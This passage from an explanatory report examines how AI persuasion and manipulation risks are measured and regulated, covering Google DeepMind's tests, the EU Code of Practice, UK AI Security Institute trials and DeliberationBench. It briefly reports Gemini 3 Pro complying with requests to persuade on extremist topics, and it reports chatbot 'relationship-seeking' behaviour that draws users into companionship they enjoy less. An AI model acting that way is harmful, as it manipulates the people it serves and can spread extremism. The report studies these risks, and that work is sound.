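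These tests therefore measure whether people resist persuasion, but not whether they would choose to talk to the chatbot. Participants had to exchange at least five rounds of messages, and in the policy studies they could not leave the browser window, which also stopped them from checking the chatbot's claims. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their studies only partly address manipulation of whole societies and do not cover personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people. The finding that Gemini 3 Pro is below the level is thus mainly evidence about ordinary adults in a single conversation. Applying it to an election, or to a lonely person targeted by a fraudster, would require further assumptions.

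A recruiter who can send unlimited messages might need only a model that will write them, so for recruitment, whether a model will help may matter more than its average persuasive effect. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never did, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Outside testers cited by Google DeepMind ran about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy and found few openly harmful replies. The two tests may have used different requests or definitions of harm, and neither measured whether the replies would persuade anyone.

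Like Google DeepMind, xAI keeps harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation next to weapons and cyberattacks.

### Two audiences in the European rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its definition of harmful manipulation, which the European Partnership for Democracy (2025) quotes, covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Manipulation that reaches only a few people can therefore count if those people make high-stakes decisions. A pensioner who loses their life savings to a chatbot is in neither group, unless the same fraud affects a great many people.

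The Act itself may protect that pensioner. Akbulut and colleagues describe Article 5 as prohibiting AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That description does not require many victims. But Article 5 would be hard to apply to a chatbot that shifts a million people's views on a tax by one point each, because few of them could show significant harm. The Code's phrase about large populations fits that case better.

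Companies that sign the Code must write scenarios for each risk, gather information that does not depend on the model, test the model, estimate the risk and monitor it after release (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the text). A company could consider users' choices at several of these steps, for instance by counting how many people ask its chatbot about an election or how many keep talking after it raises politics. The commitments do not specify a level of reach or effect that would be unacceptable, so a company could also rely mostly on experiments that assign people a conversation.

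The European Partnership for Democracy, which campaigns on elections, wants the Code's list of risks to be more concrete and to name threats such as personalised advertisements and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. The suggestion has merit, because a false message about an election can harm people by keeping them from voting, even if it doesn't change their political opinions. Companies can show compliance with the Act without following the Code, but the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

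### The UK institute's research on human influence

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, lists human influence as a research area separate from criminal misuse and from AI's effects on society. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the institute explains that its researchers prefer randomised trials with people to automated tests of a model's arguments because an argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already thought and where they encounter it. Active-audience researchers have also argued that persuasiveness depends partly on the audience.

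The institute has run such trials with nearly 100,000 people. Its programme includes the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, as well as work on deception and on what Gausen calls relationship-seeking, which is AI behaviour that encourages users to bond with the AI. In studies that followed people over time, users sought more AI companionship but enjoyed it less. A moderate amount of relationship-seeking produced the strongest attachment.

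These findings complicate the idea that choice protects users. Most persuasion experiments ignore choice, and the media studies treat it as coming from the audience, but here the software influenced whether people wanted to return. If that is right, a companion chatbot can increase its reach among existing users, which a test that measures only how much one conversation changes their views would miss. The institute has also measured political reach directly, in its survey of British voters at the 2024 election.

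The institute's Challenge Fund supported a study that considers audiences more explicitly. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 false or misleading items that the charity Full Fact had checked and that were, or may have been, made or altered with AI. For each, they asked whether people believed it and whether those who did had the means and motive to act on it. They judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm, 24 of them because too few people had believed the claim.

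Of the possible harms Full Fact identified, 39 could have affected a large part of society and only one a specific individual. This does not show that targeted threats are rare, because fact-checkers mostly see material that circulates in public and would seldom see a private conversation in which an AI deceives one person. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement, and Full Fact was certain of AI involvement in only 33 of the 112 cases.

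### Judging whether a change of mind is a good one

Measuring how far a voter's opinion moves doesn't show whether a chatbot misled the voter or taught them something. Fact-checking the chatbot solves only part of this problem, and people disagree about which opinions are better. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the opinion changes a chatbot produces with those that follow a deliberative poll. This proposed standard avoids deciding which opinions are right.

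James Fishkin, a political scientist, developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the same people again. The changes in their answers suggest what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

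If deliberation raised support for a carbon tax by one point and lowered support for a tax credit by one point, a chatbot that had the same effects would do well on this standard. A chatbot that had the opposite effects would do badly, although an ordinary persuasion experiment would find equally large effects for both.

In the test, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six leading models. Three quarters of them discussed subjects from four earlier deliberative polls, which covered 65 proposals, and the rest formed a control group that talked about travel. The researchers encouraged people in the first group to treat the model as a discussion partner and did not set it up to argue for a side. About 44% of that group said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, their average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, while the control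 group showed no such pattern.

This is encouraging evidence about chatbots that nobody has instructed to persuade. It is less informative about particular issues, because a chatbot could follow the polls on most proposals and still be badly slanted on one. Half of the 12 subjects concerned how chatbots should behave, which is not a typical political topic. Hewitt and colleagues caution that similar results may come from different processes, and they do not recommend training models to match the polls. The researchers assigned the subjects, so the study does not show how people's views change when they choose their own questions and ask them in a one-sided way.

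The original deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chatbot conversations did not narrow it. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not clearly more than in the control group. The gap may not have narrowed because each participant talked only with a machine, whereas a deliberative poll makes people listen to fellow citizens who disagree with them.
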